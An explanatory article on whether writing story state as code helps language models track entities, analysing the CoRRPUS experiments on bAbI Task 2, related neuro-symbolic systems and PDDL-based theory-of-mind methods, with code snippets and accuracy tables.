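# Representing story state as code: do code-writing language models reason better than models prompted in natural language?

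## What it takes to follow a story

State tracking means keeping a correct account of a situation as a text changes it, such as where each person is, who holds which object, and whether a door is open. Readers do this all the time, mostly without noticing, and artificial intelligence researchers have studied versions of the problem since the 1960s. A language model (a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) can either try to answer questions about the story directly in ordinary words or write a small program whose parts stand for the characters, objects and places. In the second method, it updates the program's values sentence by sentence and takes the answer from the final values. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked whether writing the program makes a model more accurate on problems that take several steps and, if so, which part of the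 procedure causes the improvement.

The following four sentences come, with small changes, from an example by Dong, Martin and Callison-Burch (2022), in *CORRPUS*:

Mary moved to the bathroom. She picked up the football there. John went to the kitchen. Mary walked to the garden.

The football is in the garden, although the last sentence doesn't mention it. A reader can work this out by combining the second and fourth sentences with the outside knowledge that things people carry move with them. A change that the text leaves unstated is an implied change. The story state is the set of facts that hold at a given point, and the table shows it from before the first sentence to after the last.

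| Point in the story | Mary | John | Who has the football | Where the football is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | unknown | unknown | nobody | unknown |
| 1. Mary moved to the bathroom | bathroom | unknown | nobody | unknown |
| 2. She picked up the football there | bathroom | unknown | Mary | bathroom |
| 3. John went to the kitchen | bathroom | kitchen | Mary | bathroom |
| 4. Mary walked to the garden | garden | kitchen | Mary | garden |

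Many researchers call this ability entity tracking. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, describe it as maintaining and updating a picture of the things in a text, whose states the reader often has to infer. In their example, a box contains only a key, and once someone removes the key, readers infer that the box is empty.

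A correct answer to one short story is weak evidence of tracking. In the football story, naming the last place mentioned also gives "garden". That shortcut fails on a longer story with much the same events, from a University of Nebraska Omaha site. Mary carries the football to the garden, other characters make four moves between other rooms, and Mary then drops the ball. The football is still in the garden, but the last place mentioned so far is the kitchen. A few lines later, Mary takes the ball again and goes to the hallway, and John goes to the kitchen. The right answer is now the hallway.

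### Updating the state

The problem has a simple formal statement. Take a story of n sentences, S₁ to Sₙ, and a starting state W₀. After each sentence an update U turns the old state into a new one:

Wᵢ = U(Wᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ)

The last update produces Wₙ, and the answer to a question such as "Where is the football?" comes from Wₙ alone. Dong and colleagues number the sentences from S₀ to Sₙ, which gives one more sentence than there are updates; counting from 1 removes the mismatch. In the football story, n is 4, and the table's five rows are W₀ to W₄. Because each state is built from the previous one, an error at sentence 2 can make the answer after sentence 4 wrong.

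In *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), the world state is simply the union of the states of all the entities in it. That makes it tempting to follow each entity separately, and for Mary and John this works. It fails for the football, whose location depends on Mary's. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, writes the dependency as a rule with two cases. In slightly simplified notation, O(i) is the object's location after sentence i, H(i) is its holder, and P(x, i) is the location of person x:

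```
O(i) = P(H(i), i)    if somebody holds the object
O(i) = O(i − 1)      if nobody does
```

After sentence 4, Mary holds the football and is in the garden, so the football is there too. If she later put it down and left, the second line would keep it in the garden. Liu checked the rule on 1,200 test stories of this type. Given the correct holders and people's correct locations, it reproduced every object location. So these stories require very little knowledge, and the hard part is applying it at the right moments over many sentences.

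Researchers in logic-based AI, the older tradition that represents knowledge as formulas, ran into both cases long ago. The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a domain with M actions and N properties would need almost M × N extra formulas to state what the actions leave unchanged. The usual remedy is to assume by default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. That default is enough to handle John's trip to the kitchen.

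Following Mary's walk to the garden also requires knowing that the football she is holding moves with her. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, addresses the ramification problem, which is how to account for the indirect effects of actions. His main example is an electric circuit in which flipping a switch also turns on a light. He points out that a statement that two facts go together is not enough to determine what happens, because it doesn't give the direction of cause. For example, "a held object is where its holder is" would still be true if Mary dropped the ball as she left the bathroom. Readers don't consider this possibility because they rely on a directed rule that moving a person moves the object they hold, and a machine needs some equivalent rule.

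### The bAbI tasks

The football story imitates the bAbI tasks, 20 small question-answering tests that Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). They modelled the tasks on software testing, so each one checks a single skill, as far as possible in isolation, and a failure points to a particular weakness. A person who can read the language could in principle score 100%.

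A simulator that works like an old text adventure game generates the stories. Its world typically has four people, six places and three objects. The simulator carries out commands such as "joe go playground", and a simple grammar turns them into English with some varied wording, so "get" may become "picked up", "grabbed" or "took". Because the simulator holds the true state throughout, it can supply the right answer to any question about that state.

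Task 2, "Two Supporting Facts", uses only three commands (go, get and drop) and asks where an object is. A supporting fact is a sentence that the answer depends on. In the football story, these are the second and fourth sentences, and the others are distractions. There can be many distractions, since the Task 2 stories in Liu's data average about 22 sentences and the longest has 88. The answer is a single word, either right or wrong. Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing.

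Every bAbI story starts as a list of commands to a program, which affects any comparison between words and code. A model that converts the English back into function calls is reversing the last step of the story's production, and it has only a handful of verbs to handle. Drożdż and Heilbron object to a related test, in which objects move between numbered boxes, because it resembles executing a program more than understanding language. The objection applies to bAbI too. Task 2 does test whether a system keeps a state correct over many steps, but success there is weak evidence that the same method would handle a novelist's prose, where finding the events is itself hard.

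### Prompts, programs and interpreters

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model. In natural-language prompting, the prompt contains the story and the question in ordinary words, and the model replies in words. The user may add worked examples of the task, and a one-shot prompt has exactly one. A user can also get the model to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. For the football story, these steps might be "Mary has the football; Mary is now in the garden; so the football is in the garden".

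A code-trained model is a language model trained on a large amount of program code as well as ordinary text. Dong and colleagues used one, OpenAI's Codex, for CoRRPUS, their system for representing short stories as Python classes. A code prompt presents the problem as program code, whether or not anyone runs it.

The Python documentation's glossary defines a class as a template for creating objects. A programmer might define a class for characters and use it to create Mary and John. Each object can have attributes, which hold its current state, and functions that change that state. Execution means running code in an interpreter, a program that carries out the code exactly as written. Without an interpreter, a language model can still simulate the code by working out in its own text what the code would do, but this can go wrong in ways that execution cannot.

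Here is the football story as a very plain Python program, with one line for each sentence:

```python
class Thing:
    location = "unknown"

mary, john, football = Thing(), Thing(), Thing()

mary.location = "bathroom"          # Mary moved to the bathroom.
football.location = mary.location   # She picked up the football there.
john.location = "kitchen"           # John went to the kitchen.
mary.location = "garden"            # Mary walked to the garden.

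print(football.location)
```

The program prints "bathroom", which is wrong, even though every line is a reasonable translation of its sentence and the interpreter makes no error. A variable keeps its value until some line assigns a new one, so in any program things stay put by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar policy in classical AI, the "sleeping dog" strategy of changing what has changed and leaving the rest of the data alone. It also describes how this can fail. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard may not register that the spoon in the cup has moved too, and this program makes the same mistake with the football.

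There are two obvious ways to fix this. The model can infer that the ball is now in the garden and add a line that moves it there. Alternatively, someone can supply an action function, which is a reusable function that encodes how one kind of event changes the state. A function called go, for example, could take a person and a place and move the person there with everything they are carrying. The model then only has to identify "walked to" as a case of going and fill in the names. That is much easier, and how much of the result can be credited to the model depends on who wrote go.

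### Four differences between words and code

A system that reasons in words and one that reasons in code can differ in the model's training, the form of the prompt, the knowledge a person wrote into it, and whether anyone runs the code.

Training on code might improve a model's state tracking in general, perhaps because programs are full of variables whose values change. If so, the improvement should also appear when the model gets the story and the question in plain English. Researchers can test this by giving the same prompt to models with and without code training. If those models also differ in size or in the rest of their training, the result is less certain, so the cleanest test compares two copies of one model, only one of which has had the extra code training.

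To isolate the effect of the prompt's form, an experimenter gives the same model the same information in English and in code. Code that tracks a story makes the model write down a value for each person and object as it goes, whereas a bare question in English lets it answer immediately. A difference in performance could therefore come from the notation or from writing the facts down. A chain of thought that records the same facts in English sentences is a better comparison for the code.

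The knowledge a person puts into a prompt is easy to overlook because it can look like part of the format. Even an empty character class with attributes for location and inventory hints that places and possessions matter. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their user has to know in advance which information is important for the task. A ready-made go function adds much more, since it contains the rule about carried objects. bAbI requires little of this knowledge. In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021), Nye, Tessler and colleagues wrote theirs in fewer than 200 lines of Python, including checks that nobody picks up an object from another room. But it covers almost everything that Task 2 was meant to make a system learn. Weston and colleagues foresaw that people would be tempted to hand-code solutions and said that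 this was not the tasks' purpose. The rule about carried objects can also be written in English, for example as "whatever a person is carrying moves with that person", so a comparison can include it in both the code and the natural-language prompts.

Running the code removes one source of error, since an interpreter still has the stored value of a variable after 80 lines. But it also prevents a model from using the story to correct for bad code. A model that reads the faulty program above, with the story in its comments, might well answer "garden" correctly despite the code, while the interpreter will print "bathroom" every time. Some programs also fail to run, and Dong and colleagues warn that the code their system produces is not guaranteed to. Execution could therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how good the code is.

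Suppose an experimenter replaces an ordinary model answering in English with a code-trained model that fills in Python classes, and adds a hand-written go function and an interpreter. If accuracy rises, any of the four changes, or some combination of them, could be responsible, so a fair comparison changes one at a time. If each change is either present or absent, there are sixteen combinations, but four are impossible because an interpreter can't run answers written in words. Few experiments are likely to test all of the remaining twelve. The number of worked examples also has to stay constant. Earlier studies of Task 2 gave their models anywhere from zero to ten examples, so Dong and colleagues reran several of the older methods with one. To attribute a gain to the code notation, an experimenter has to keep the model, the worked example and the rule about carried objects the same for both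 prompts, and leave out the interpreter.

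## The main experiment: Codex writes short stories as Python classes

Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story in which Amy, carrying her laptop, goes to the dorm and then to the cafeteria. They asked GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2020, where the laptop was, and it answered that it was in the dorm. GPT-3 had applied the rule that a carried object moves with its carrier to Amy's first move but not to her second.

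With CoRRPUS, Dong and colleagues try to prevent such errors by having a code-trained model write down the story state. The first version of the paper appeared in December 2022, and the final one in July 2023, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The team sent every code prompt to code-davinci-002, a version of Codex that was then free for researchers. They didn't retrain the model, so CoRRPUS works entirely through the prompt.

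### The classes and the worked example

A CoRRPUS prompt is an unfinished Python file, which Codex completes by predicting the text that comes next. For bAbI Task 2, the file begins with one worked example containing a short story in comments (lines that Python ignores), the class definitions, and a finished function, story(), that updates the state for each sentence. A new story with its own setup follows, and Codex has to complete story() in the same way.

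The worked example in the paper is the football story from the previous section, with small changes of wording. Condensed a little and with some names changed, its setup looks like this:

```python
class Character:
    def __init__(self, name):
        self.name, self.location, self.inventory = name, "", []

class Item:
    def __init__(self, name):
        self.name, self.location, self.carrier = name, "", None

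class World:
    def __init__(self):
        self.mary, self.john = Character("Mary"), Character("John")
        self.football = Item("football")
```

Python runs the function `__init__` whenever a program creates a new object, and `self` refers to that object. New characters and items therefore start with a name and a blank location. Characters also start with an empty inventory, and items start with no carrier. The World class holds everyone and everything in this story, and `story()` is one of its methods.

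This setup already does part of the task for Codex. The prompt lists the people and objects in each new story, so Codex doesn't have to decide who and what to follow. The classes also have slots for exactly the facts covered by the questions in Task 2.

### Three ways of writing the updates

Dong and colleagues tried three styles of prompt that share this setup and differ in how story() handles the sentences. In the simplest, which they call Comment Only, each sentence appears as a comment, and Codex writes the update below it. With the same updates as the worked example in the paper, the football story looks like this:

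```python
def story(self):
    # Sentence 1: Mary moved to the bathroom.
    self.mary.location = "bathroom"
    # Sentence 2: She picked up the football there.
    self.mary.inventory.append("football")
    # Sentence 3: John went to the kitchen.
    self.john.location = "kitchen"
    # Sentence 4: Mary walked to the garden.
    self.mary.location = "garden"
    self.football.location = "garden"
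```

The last sentence mentions only Mary but gets two lines of code. The second line records the implied change, and in a new story Codex has to write such lines on its own. Each time somebody moves, it has to check which objects that person is still carrying, perhaps picked up many sentences earlier, and write a new location for each.

The example also tracks the story state incompletely. When Mary gets the football, the code adds it to her inventory but leaves its location blank. The location stays blank through John's trip to the kitchen, although the football is in the bathroom, and the code fills it in only in the last line. This is enough for a question about where the football ends up in this story, but to answer a question asked right after someone picks something up, Codex would need a kind of update that the example doesn't demonstrate.

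The next style, Specific Functions, turns every sentence into a function of its own. The sentence becomes the function's name, and Codex has to write what the function does. This excerpt shows the first and last of the four calls, and the function for the last sentence:

```python
def story(self):
    self.mary_moved_to_the_bathroom()
    # ... two more calls, one for each sentence ...
    self.mary_walked_to_the_garden()

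def mary_walked_to_the_garden(self):
    self.mary.location = "garden"
    self.football.location = "garden"
```

The updates are the same as before, and Codex has just as much to work out. The functions aren't practically reusable, since mary_walked_to_the_garden can only move Mary and the football to the garden. Only the layout has changed, with each sentence now appearing once in the comments at the top, once in the list of calls and once as a function name.

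In the Abstract Functions style, the prompt supplies action functions that work for any character, place or object. With some variables renamed, they look like this:

```python
def go(self, person, place):
    person.location = place
    for item in person.inventory:
        item.location = place

def pick_up(self, person, item):
    person.inventory.append(item)
    item.location = person.location
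    item.carrier = person

def story(self):
    self.go(self.mary, "bathroom")
    self.pick_up(self.mary, self.football)
    self.go(self.john, "kitchen")
    self.go(self.mary, "garden")
```

The last two lines of `go` loop over the character's inventory and give each carried object the character's new location. When Mary leaves for the garden with the football, Codex no longer has to keep track of the football or even mention it.

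| Prompt style | What Codex writes for "Mary walked to the garden" | What moves the football |
|---|---|---|
| Comment Only | New locations for Mary and the football | A line that Codex has to think of |
| Specific Functions | The same two lines, inside a function | A line that Codex has to think of |
| Abstract Functions | One call to go, with Mary and the garden | The loop in go, which a person wrote |

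### Results on 1,000 test items

Dong and colleagues tested each method once on the 1,000 test items of Task 2, with one worked example in the prompt. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero, so repeating a run should change little. They compared the code prompts with four prompts in ordinary language. Two simply gave the story and the question, one to GPT-3 and the other to Codex. A third asked GPT-3 for a chain of thought. The fourth used Selection-Inference, a method by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins in which the model first picks out the sentences relevant to the question and then draws a conclusion from them.

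| Model | Kind of prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random guessing | 25% |
| GPT-3 | Selection-Inference | 29.3% |
| GPT-3 | Chain of thought | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 | Story and question in words | 56.5% |
| Codex | Story and question in words | 57.8% |
| Codex | Code, Comment Only | 67.0% |
| Codex | Code, Specific Functions | 78.7% |
| Codex | Code, Abstract Functions | 99.1% |

The whole distance from GPT-3 in words to the best code prompt is 42.6 points. It breaks down into four steps:

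| Change | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Codex, both in words | 56.5% to 57.8% | 1.3 |
| Words to Comment Only | 57.8% to 67.0% | 9.2 |
| Comment Only to Specific Functions | 67.0% to 78.7% | 11.7 |
| Specific Functions to Abstract Functions | 78.7% to 99.1% | 20.4 |

Dong and colleagues say in the text that the first two code styles beat GPT-3 by 12% and 22%. Their table gives 10.5 and 22.2 points, so the 12% looks like a mistake.

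If the 1,000 test items are treated as independent draws, the difference between two scores near 57% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points either way. The 1.3-point gain from switching models is well inside that margin, so it could be due to chance. The other three gains are well outside it. The margin accounts only for which stories are in the test set. Every score also depends on the single worked example in the prompt, and a different example might have moved some scores by several points.

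The GPT-3 scores hint at how much examples matter. Nye and colleagues had reported 29.0% for GPT-3 on the same task with no example, and Dong and colleagues got 56.5% with one. If nothing else in the two set-ups explains that 27.5-point difference, adding one example helped more than moving from GPT-3 prompted in natural language to Specific Functions. We therefore can't be confident that 56.5% was the best GPT-3 could do with natural-language prompts. Dong and colleagues say they gave GPT-3 only one example partly because of the price of using it, though the CoRRPUS prompts also had only one.

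The most surprising of the four natural-language results is the chain-of-thought score. GPT-3 scored 46.4% when it wrote out intermediate steps, 10.1 points lower than when it answered directly. Dong and colleagues took this prompt from Creswell and colleagues, who had used it with five examples and other models, and cut it to one example. They didn't design it as an English counterpart of the Python classes. The low score therefore applies to one way of reasoning in words, tested with one example, and leaves open how well a written record of the story state would have worked in English.

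### Does the gain come from training on code?

Dong and colleagues attribute the results to the kind of model they used. They argue that GPT-3 is known to be bad at multi-step reasoning, while code-trained models "represent knowledge symbolically and therefore are better at logical reasoning". If training on code has this effect in general, Codex should beat GPT-3 on the same English prompt, and it did, by 13 questions in 1,000.

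In an earlier version of the paper, Dong and colleagues did not compare their results with Codex prompted in natural language, and they concluded that code-trained models can use symbolic information to reason in several steps. In the published version, they added the comparison, remarked that the increase in accuracy is not solely due to Codex, and credited code-based prompting in the conclusion. They kept the sentence about representing knowledge symbolically, although the new result counts against its simplest reading.

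Training on code might still be what lets a model use a prompt full of classes and functions, even if it doesn't help when the model reads and answers in English. Testing this would require giving the code prompts to GPT-3. If GPT-3 scored about 66% with Comment Only, the prompt would explain that gain. If it stayed near 57%, the gain would depend on combining a code prompt with a code-trained model.

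Dong and colleagues didn't run this test, but in their conclusion they suggest that the result holds for both kinds of model. They may have been thinking of the English prompts, on which the two models did about equally well, but none of their experiments tests GPT-3 on a CoRRPUS prompt. Cost may be the reason, since Codex was free and a prompt with several class definitions and a worked example is long.

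Even the comparison using natural-language prompts isn't quite a clean test of training on code. *COTTAGE* (Dong, 2023), a master's thesis that builds on CoRRPUS, describes Codex as GPT-3 trained further on code from GitHub, which would make the two models close relatives. But code-davinci-002 was a later release than the original Codex, and it may differ from the experiment's GPT-3 in other ways. A real benefit of code training could in principle be masked by some other disadvantage, though there's no sign of one.

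### What the prompts themselves add

With Codex as the model in both conditions, switching from the natural-language prompt to Comment Only raised accuracy by 9.2 points. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of notation, but the code prompt also made Codex write an update for each sentence, named the people and objects in advance, and included a worked example in which a football moves with Mary as she carries it. Any of these differences could explain the gain without Python syntax itself helping.

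The next gain, 11.7 points, is harder to explain. Specific Functions contains no rule that Comment Only lacks, and the updates in the two worked examples are identical. Yet putting the same updates into separate functions helped more than switching from English to code. Repeating each sentence more often may have helped, as may placing each update next to a name that restates it. Dong and colleagues don't discuss the difference for bAbI. Two layouts of the same program scored almost 12 points apart, so "code" is too broad a name for what is being tested. A different layout of the English prompt might have changed its score as well.

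The action functions brought the largest gain, removing 204 of the 213 errors that remained under Specific Functions. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence for the importance of abstraction, and in a sense it is, but people supplied the abstraction. In the printed example, the eight lines that define go and pick_up contain almost all the rules needed for carrying things. Dropping an object would take one more short function, which the example leaves out because nobody in the story drops anything. Codex only has to sort sentences into three kinds of event and pick out the names, which is fairly easy when each sentence describes a single event and there are few possible verbs.

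Dong and colleagues write that one example is enough for Codex to reason about these stories as long as the prompt provides the functions. They also describe CoRRPUS as needing minimal hand engineering, which is fair for Task 2 compared with the more elaborate program of Nye and colleagues, whose system had already scored 100%. Eight lines are enough because the world of Task 2 is tiny. On Dong and colleagues' second test, which uses longer prose, the hand-written functions did worse than either of the other code styles.

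Dong and colleagues could easily have checked how much of the 20.4-point gain comes from the rule and how much from the code. They could have stated the rule in a sentence of the English prompt and in a comment of the Comment Only prompt. If either prompt had then scored much higher, the rule itself would explain part of the gain. If neither had, the gain would seem to come from the model no longer having to apply the rule afresh at every move, in stories that often run to 20 sentences or more. They report neither test, so their results don't show whether the code helps because it gives the model the rule or because it applies the rule reliably.

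### Did an interpreter run the code?

Interpreters apply rules reliably, so it matters a good deal whether one ran the code. But it makes little difference for Comment Only and Specific Functions, because Codex itself writes that the football's location is "garden", and running the program just returns the last location Codex wrote.

With Abstract Functions, the generated lines are calls such as "Mary goes to the garden" and never state where the football is. Finding the answer requires running the calls in order, updating the inventories and moving the carried objects. An interpreter would do this without mistakes. A language model could try to simulate it, but that gets harder as the list of calls grows.

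Dong and colleagues describe the last step in two ways. In the published paper, story() ends with a print() call that gives the answer to the question. This suggests that they ran the program and compared its output with the correct answer, though they don't explicitly say they ran it. In the earlier version, they gave the finished World class to GPT-3, which answered the question. Dong repeats the earlier account in the thesis.

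All three texts report the same scores, 67.0%, 78.7% and 99.1%. Two different ways of getting an answer from a program would be very unlikely to produce the same scores on all three prompts, so the descriptions probably refer to a single set of results, and at least one of them is inaccurate or incomplete. The two descriptions might also be compatible. If "the finished World class" means the values that remained after the program had run, GPT-3 only had to look up the football's location in a list, whereas if it means the text of the program, GPT-3 had to simulate the whole story.

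The prompts printed in the paper don't settle the matter, because two of them would crash. The code blocks above correct the mistakes. In the original Abstract Functions example, the function is named pick_up, but story() calls pickup. The function also expects an argument called item, but the call supplies one called object. Either mismatch would cause an error. The paper's explanation of the style contains a similar mismatch, with a go function that takes a location and a call that passes it a destination. In the Specific Functions example, the definitions leave out the `self` that Python requires, so the first call would fail. None of the three printed examples ends in a print() call.

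Dong and colleagues could easily have introduced these errors when they prepared the figure. If the real prompt had contained the mismatched call, Codex would probably have copied it into many stories, and nearly every program in which somebody picked something up would have crashed. Running those programs in an interpreter could not have produced 99.1%. So either the real prompts differed from the printed ones, or a language model read the code, in which case a missing underscore would hardly matter.

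If an interpreter ran the programs, the 99.1% shows that Codex is very good at translating simple sentences into function calls, and the reasoning about the football took place in eight hand-written lines of code. If GPT-3 read the unexecuted programs, the result would be far more remarkable. GPT-3 would have had to simulate the function calls itself, and Codex's rewriting of the plain sentences would have raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 99.1%. The first explanation is much more likely because it fits the published description and requires no unexplained jump in GPT-3's abilities.

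Dong and colleagues warn that generated code may not run, but they don't report how many programs failed, so the warning doesn't settle the question either. If a failed program counted as a wrong answer, at most nine of the 1,000 programs with action functions crashed. The paper doesn't break down the errors, so those nine wrong answers might equally have come from a misread verb or a missing call.

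### CoRRPUS inside a running game

In the thesis, Dong applied CoRRPUS to a task where the code has to run. COTTAGE generates text adventure games, in which a player types commands and reads descriptions of what happens. The locations, characters and items are Python objects in a running program. After each command, GPT-3 writes a description, and GPT-3.5 then writes Python that updates the objects to match. Dong used GPT-3.5, a later general-purpose model, because OpenAI had withdrawn Codex by then.

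In one game, set in a school for wizards, the player destroys a cloak, and the update changes the cloak's description to a pile of ashes. When the player then tries to take the cloak, GPT-3 describes soft, luxurious fabric. A separate check compares this text with the stored state and rejects it, so GPT-3 writes a new description in which the fabric is charred.

Dong also tested the game with the updates switched off and everything else unchanged, which is a cleaner comparison than any in the bAbI experiment. In ordinary play, both versions gave consistent replies every time. When Dong typed commands intended to provoke contradictions, the version with updates replied consistently 86% of the time and the version without them 53%. The test was small, since Dong was the only judge and played five games with each version. The updates were also not always sensible. In one case, the model rewrote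 several characters' descriptions after the player had only walked south. A version with hand-written rules did slightly better on the same kind of commands, at 92%.

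## Systems in which a fixed program keeps the state

With CoRRPUS's action functions, Codex wrote little more than a list of calls, but it still produced a new program for every story. Other systems leave even less to the model. It reads a sentence and names the event in a fixed format, and a program that people wrote beforehand keeps the story state and makes every change to it. The update U from the first section then splits into two parts:

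```
aᵢ = T(Sᵢ)          the language model translates sentence i into an action
Wᵢ = F(Wᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)    the program applies the action to the state
```

All the knowledge about how the world works is in F, including the rule that a carried object moves with its carrier. F applies its rules the same way every time, so if they are right, any errors in the state come from T. If the model translates each sentence correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it translates all n sentences of a story correctly with probability pⁿ. The Task 2 stories described earlier average about 22 sentences, so p has to be about 99.8% for 95% of the stories to be translated without a mistake. Mistakes in irrelevant sentences don't affect the answer, so a somewhat lower p is enough in practice.

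### GPT-3 and a small simulator

Nye and colleagues used GPT-3 for T. Their prompt lists three commands (go, pickup and drop) and gives eight sample translations, such as "Max journeyed to the bathroom" into go(Max, bathroom). Given a second prompt with four examples, GPT-3 turns the question "Where is the football?" into a query for the football's location. Neither prompt explains what the commands do.

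The simulator is a short Python program. It keeps a table of every person, place and object, and adds an entry whenever a new name comes up, so, unlike in CoRRPUS, nobody has to list the characters in advance. Its `go` function moves a person and everything in that person's inventory. The simulator checks that a command is possible before carrying it out.

This combination answered all 200 held-out Task 2 questions correctly, while GPT-3 alone scored 29.0%. Nye and colleagues also tried replacing the simulator with a neural network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3 proposed ten answers, and the network picked the one it rated most likely to follow from the story. This version scored 32.5%.

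A perfect score on 200 questions is consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 98.5%. Even so, if these stories were of typical length, GPT-3 translated over 4,000 sentences without a mistake that changed an answer. The 29.0% baseline is weak, since GPT-3 did far better with one worked example in the CoRRPUS experiments.

The simulator can also check stories as GPT-3 writes them. In another test, GPT-3 was given ten sample stories and wrote new ones a sentence at a time. If Daniel has picked up the apple and GPT-3 continues with "Mary dropped the apple there", the simulator rejects the sentence because its state lists Daniel as the holder, and GPT-3 generates another. Across 50 stories, the simulator rejected 53.1% of the sentences GPT-3 proposed, and every story had at least one rejection. Not all of these were strict contradictions, because the simulator also rejects sentences that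 send people to the room they are already in. Nye and colleagues don't report how many rejections were of this kind.

For a harder test, they used CLUTRR, a collection of short, human-written stories about families. A logic solver replaced the simulator and checked each new sentence against rules such as "nobody can be their own ancestor." People who were shown a sentence the solver had rejected and a replacement it had accepted preferred the replacement 84% of the time when the story so far came from the dataset, and 79% of the time when a model had written it. With the neural checker in place of the solver, the figures were 51% and 58%, close to chance.

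### Rules that work for more than one task

Nye and colleagues wrote separate rules for each kind of story. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, criticised this as laborious and hard to reuse. They kept GPT-3 as the translator and wrote F in answer set programming, a language in which a solver works out what follows from a list of facts and rules. One of their rules is that a fact still holds at the next moment unless an event ends it, which is the classical remedy for the frame problem. The rule isn't specific to footballs or kitchens, so they could use it for many tasks.

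With a newer version of GPT-3, the system averaged 99.99% over all 20 bAbI tasks. It disagreed with the official answers on only two questions, both of which were ambiguous. Without the rules, the same GPT-3 averaged 80.34% when given a few worked examples and 86.18% with a chain of thought. On Task 2, it scored 60.8% with worked examples and 72.2% with a chain of thought. The 72.2% is a fairer baseline than 29.0%, and the system still scored almost 28 points higher.

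Two other results show how much the system depends on the translation. In StepGame, a set of puzzles about the relative positions of labelled points, it scored 92.6% on the one-step puzzles with a large version of GPT-3 and 44.7% with a smaller one, using the same rules. GPT-3 also had trouble turning clock positions into directions ("C is above D at 2 o'clock") until Yang and colleagues listed every position in the prompt.

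The other test used 400 of the CLUTRR stories, this time to answer questions about who is related to whom. The system got 363 right. Of the 37 errors, 16 came from wrong labels in the data and 21 from GPT-3's translations. In one of the mistranslated stories, Watt and Celestine ask their mother if they can play in the pool, and GPT-3's translation made one of them the other's mother. The translation error rate of about 5% is still low, but these errors remained after what Yang and colleagues call reasonable efforts to improve the prompt. GPT-3 made practically none on bAbI, where a simple grammar produces the sentences.

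### Stories about what people believe

A program can also keep track of who has seen what. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, often require this. In the classic test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the ball.

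Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PDDL-MIND*, built a system for such tests on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format that planning researchers use to describe actions. A PDDL domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. Picking something up looks like this in their file, with the variables renamed:

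```
(:action grab
  :parameters (?person ?thing ?place)
  :precondition (and (at ?person ?place) (in ?thing ?place)
                     (not (holding ?person ?thing)))
  :effect (and (holding ?person ?thing) (not (in ?thing ?place))
               (seen ?person ?thing ?place)))
```

This handles a carried object differently from CoRRPUS. Once Mary grabs the football, it has no location until she drops it. The last effect records that Mary has seen the football and where she saw it. Other actions add to the same record. For example, when a person opens a fridge, the program records that they have seen everything in it.

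The system uses the language model three times for each question:

1. The model turns the description of the setting into a PDDL problem file, which lists the objects and the starting state.
2. It translates the story into a sequence of actions from the domain file. A program goes through the sequence, applies each action whose preconditions hold, and skips the rest.
3. The model receives the accepted actions, along with what each person has seen and heard at each point, and answers the question with a chain of thought.

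The third step differs from Nye and colleagues' system, in which the simulator supplied the answer. Here the stored state does not include what somebody wants, so the model still has to reason about it.

Skipping impossible actions removes some translation errors, but the program can't identify which of two conflicting actions is wrong. If the model misses the sentence in which Mary goes to the kitchen, the program will reject her picking up the milk there, which is correct. It also accepts wrong actions that happen to be possible. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the resulting sequences by hand and found 36 (90%) fully correct. That is a good result for stories with more varied wording than bAbI's, though well short of 99.99%.

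Yi and colleagues tested PDDL-Mind on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA has 600 questions about one person searching a home, MuMa-ToM has 900 about several people who act and talk, and FanToM has roughly 10,000 about conversations that people join and leave. The table gives the accuracy of three models with an ordinary chain of thought and with PDDL-Mind. It also gives GPT-4o's accuracy with two reduced versions of PDDL-Mind.

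| Model | Method | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | PDDL-Mind | 88.3% | 88.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | PDDL-Mind without verified states | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | PDDL-Mind without a ready-made domain file | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Kimi K2 | Chain of thought | 54.2% | 58.9% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2 | PDDL-Mind | 74.5% | 77.3% | 80.0% |
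| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chain of thought | 69.4% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PDDL-Mind | 90.9% | 88.6% | 79.3% |

Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o's FanToM score is 80.0%. That is also Kimi K2's score, so it may be a copying mistake.

PDDL-Mind improved on the chain of thought by 18 to 47 points in all nine comparisons. On FanToM, though, it scored below ThoughtTracing, an earlier system that weighs several guesses about a person's thoughts and reached 87.4%. It is also unclear how PDDL-Mind compares with people on MMToM-QA. Yi and colleagues report human accuracy of 82.5%, which would put their system ahead, but Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report 93.0% in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*

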